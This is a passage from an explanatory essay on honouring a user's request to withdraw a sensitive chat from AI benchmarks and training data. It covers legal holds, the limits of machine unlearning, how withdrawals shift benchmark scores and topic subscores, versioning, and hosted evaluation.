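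OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the chats it had already preserved under the court's order. A user who had deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore could not get it erased or know when it would be. The court also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations as evidence, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

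A legal hold requires a company to keep a chat but doesn't permit it to use the chat for anything else. OpenAI said it stored the preserved data separately and restricted access to a small legal and security team. A company should also exclude such chats from its tests, because the users asked for them to be deleted and the company is keeping them only because of the lawsuit.

### Can a model forget a chat?

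If developers have only tested models on Marta's item, there is nothing to undo in the models. If a developer has trained a model on it, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without it, but no developer will retrain a large model for one conversation. Leaving the conversation out of the next model's training data takes almost no effort, though people may keep using the old model for years.

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of particular data without retraining a model from scratch. In one approach, developers divide the training data among several smaller models and combine their answers, so that they need to retrain only the model trained on the withdrawn text. This guarantees that the text's influence is removed, but it doesn't suit a single large language model. Developers usually train the existing model a little further instead, making it less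 likely to produce the withdrawn text while preserving its other abilities. They need a copy of the chat to do this, so a company that had promptly erased Marta's chat could not use the method.

Developers can test the result by giving the model the start of Marta's message and checking whether it completes the rest. They can also check whether it assigns her message a higher probability than similar messages it has never seen. Even if the model passes, other tests might still find a trace of her message. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues examined models that had unlearned material while keeping their general abilities. The models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average. That figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to reduce the cost of running them.

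Examining a finished model's parameters also can't establish whether its developer has unlearned a given example. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training with and without an example can produce the same model, so an auditor would need trustworthy records of the training process. If the model no longer repeats Marta's message in the company's tests, the company can honestly tell her so, but it shouldn't tell her that unlearning has removed every effect of her chat.

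### What withdrawals do to scores

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 benchmark items right, or 70%, and 20 people then withdraw one item each. The score falls to 69.4% (680 of 980) if the model had got all 20 right, and rises to 71.4% (700 of 980) if it had got them all wrong. In general, if a model got *c* of *n* items right, withdrawing *w* items leaves a score between (*c* − *w*)/(*n* − *w*) and *c*/(*n* − *w*), as long as the model had at least *w* right and *w* wrong answers.

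Withdrawals unrelated to the model's performance would usually move this score by less than half a point, compared with an uncertainty of nearly three points either way from having only 1,000 items. But even a small shift can matter in a close comparison. A newer model that scores 70.7% on the remaining 980 items might be better or worse than the old model, depending on how the old one did on the missing 20.

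Builders can settle this by rescoring the old model on the remaining items, which requires only a saved pass or fail for each item. They should delete the model's replies to the withdrawn items, because those may repeat what Marta wrote about Tom, but a pass mark next to a random number reveals nothing about either of them. Builders must also remove all the checks for a withdrawn item if it has several. The benchmark by Huang and colleagues has about three checks per opening message, so 20 withdrawals would remove about 65 checks.

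People also need to know which version a score refers to. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) warns that researchers may use different versions of a dataset interchangeably if the versions aren't clearly numbered. This happened with Iris, a small set of flower measurements. Researchers had used it for years before someone noticed that several versions with different measurements were in circulation. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, recommend always citing the version next to the benchmark's name. When builders retire part of a benchmark, they should also explain how to interpret older scores. For Marta's benchmark, a note could state that version 1.3 has 980 items and list every model's rescored result, without identifying the removed chats.

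### Why the topic matters more than the number

People are probably more likely to withdraw a conversation about a death than one about a spreadsheet. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 items concern grief, and the model handled 20 of those well and 20 badly. All 20 withdrawals come from this group, and the model handled 15 of them badly, perhaps because the most painful conversations are also the hardest to answer. Without any change to the model, its overall score rises only from 70% to 70.9% (695 of 980), but its score on grief rises from 50% to 75% (15 of 20).

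Rescoring keeps comparisons between models fair, but it can't restore the precision lost when items are removed. With only 20 grief items left, the margin of error for that topic is about 20 points either way, so a builder could easily miss a dangerous decline. Builders should publish the number of items per topic with each version and stop reporting a topic's score once too few remain.

Benchmark builders can also replace withdrawn items from a reserve of chats whose writers agreed to the same use. A replacement should cover the same topic, such as grief, and the builder should check on several models that it is about as difficult as the original. Testers then have to run older models on the new items before comparing models on the full set. If a company has retired an old model, the only fair comparison is on the items that both versions of the benchmark share. San Joaquin and colleagues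 point out that updating a benchmark is still much easier than updating training data, because testers can run the new version on existing models straight away.

### Reproducibility or the right to leave?

The argument for keeping withdrawn items is that scientific findings need to be checked. If a benchmark builder reports that a model encourages lonely people to depend on it, the company that made the model should be able to see the conversations and dispute the scoring. Critics also need access to flawed datasets to show what was wrong with them. Peng and colleagues describe the tension between retracting a dataset and preserving it for study, and San Joaquin and colleagues want retired benchmarks to remain available for authorised research.

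The right to withdraw a single sensitive chat should usually take priority over keeping the benchmark intact. Removing one chat changes the result by a fraction of a point, and other researchers can still check the arithmetic using saved item scores. Anyone who doubts the finding can also test it on new conversations, which is a stronger check than rerunning the same thousand. If so many people withdraw that the original finding can no longer be checked, the builder should say so next to the old result. A restricted archive could preserve the remaining items for investigators, but it shouldn't become a way to keep using withdrawn chats.

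Builders can make the conflict rarer by setting an end date. *Bowling with ChatGPT* promises to delete donated chats after three years, which is credible because the team doesn't share them with third parties. The builder of a public benchmark can't promise that every copy will disappear, but could announce that version 1 expires after two years and replace it with newly permitted chats. Careful users would then stop using the old items, even if nobody had asked for their removal. The scientific loss would be modest, because benchmarks become less useful anyway as models approach perfect scores or train on the answers.

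Hosted evaluation gives builders much more control because the benchmark stays on their server. Other people submit models and get back scores instead of downloading the conversations. When Marta withdraws, the builder deletes her item from the server and the backups, and later models are not tested on it.

How well a benchmark builder can withdraw a conversation depends on where the tested model runs. If the builder sends a user's chat to a company's model over the internet, the company receives the text and may log it, so the builder needs a contract that forbids keeping or reusing it. If the company sends its model to the builder's server, the chat stays there, but the company has to trust the builder with a valuable product. An independent institution with secure computers could hold both the chat and the model.

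Hosting a benchmark prevents researchers from reading the items to look for errors or unfair scoring, so they have to trust the host. The host can help by publishing invented examples and letting outside auditors inspect the real items on its premises. Small teams may also be unable to pay for the service. For conversations about software bugs, a public download is probably still better. For conversations like Marta's, hosting is worth the extra trouble, because a promise to honour withdrawal can hardly be kept once thousands of people have the file.
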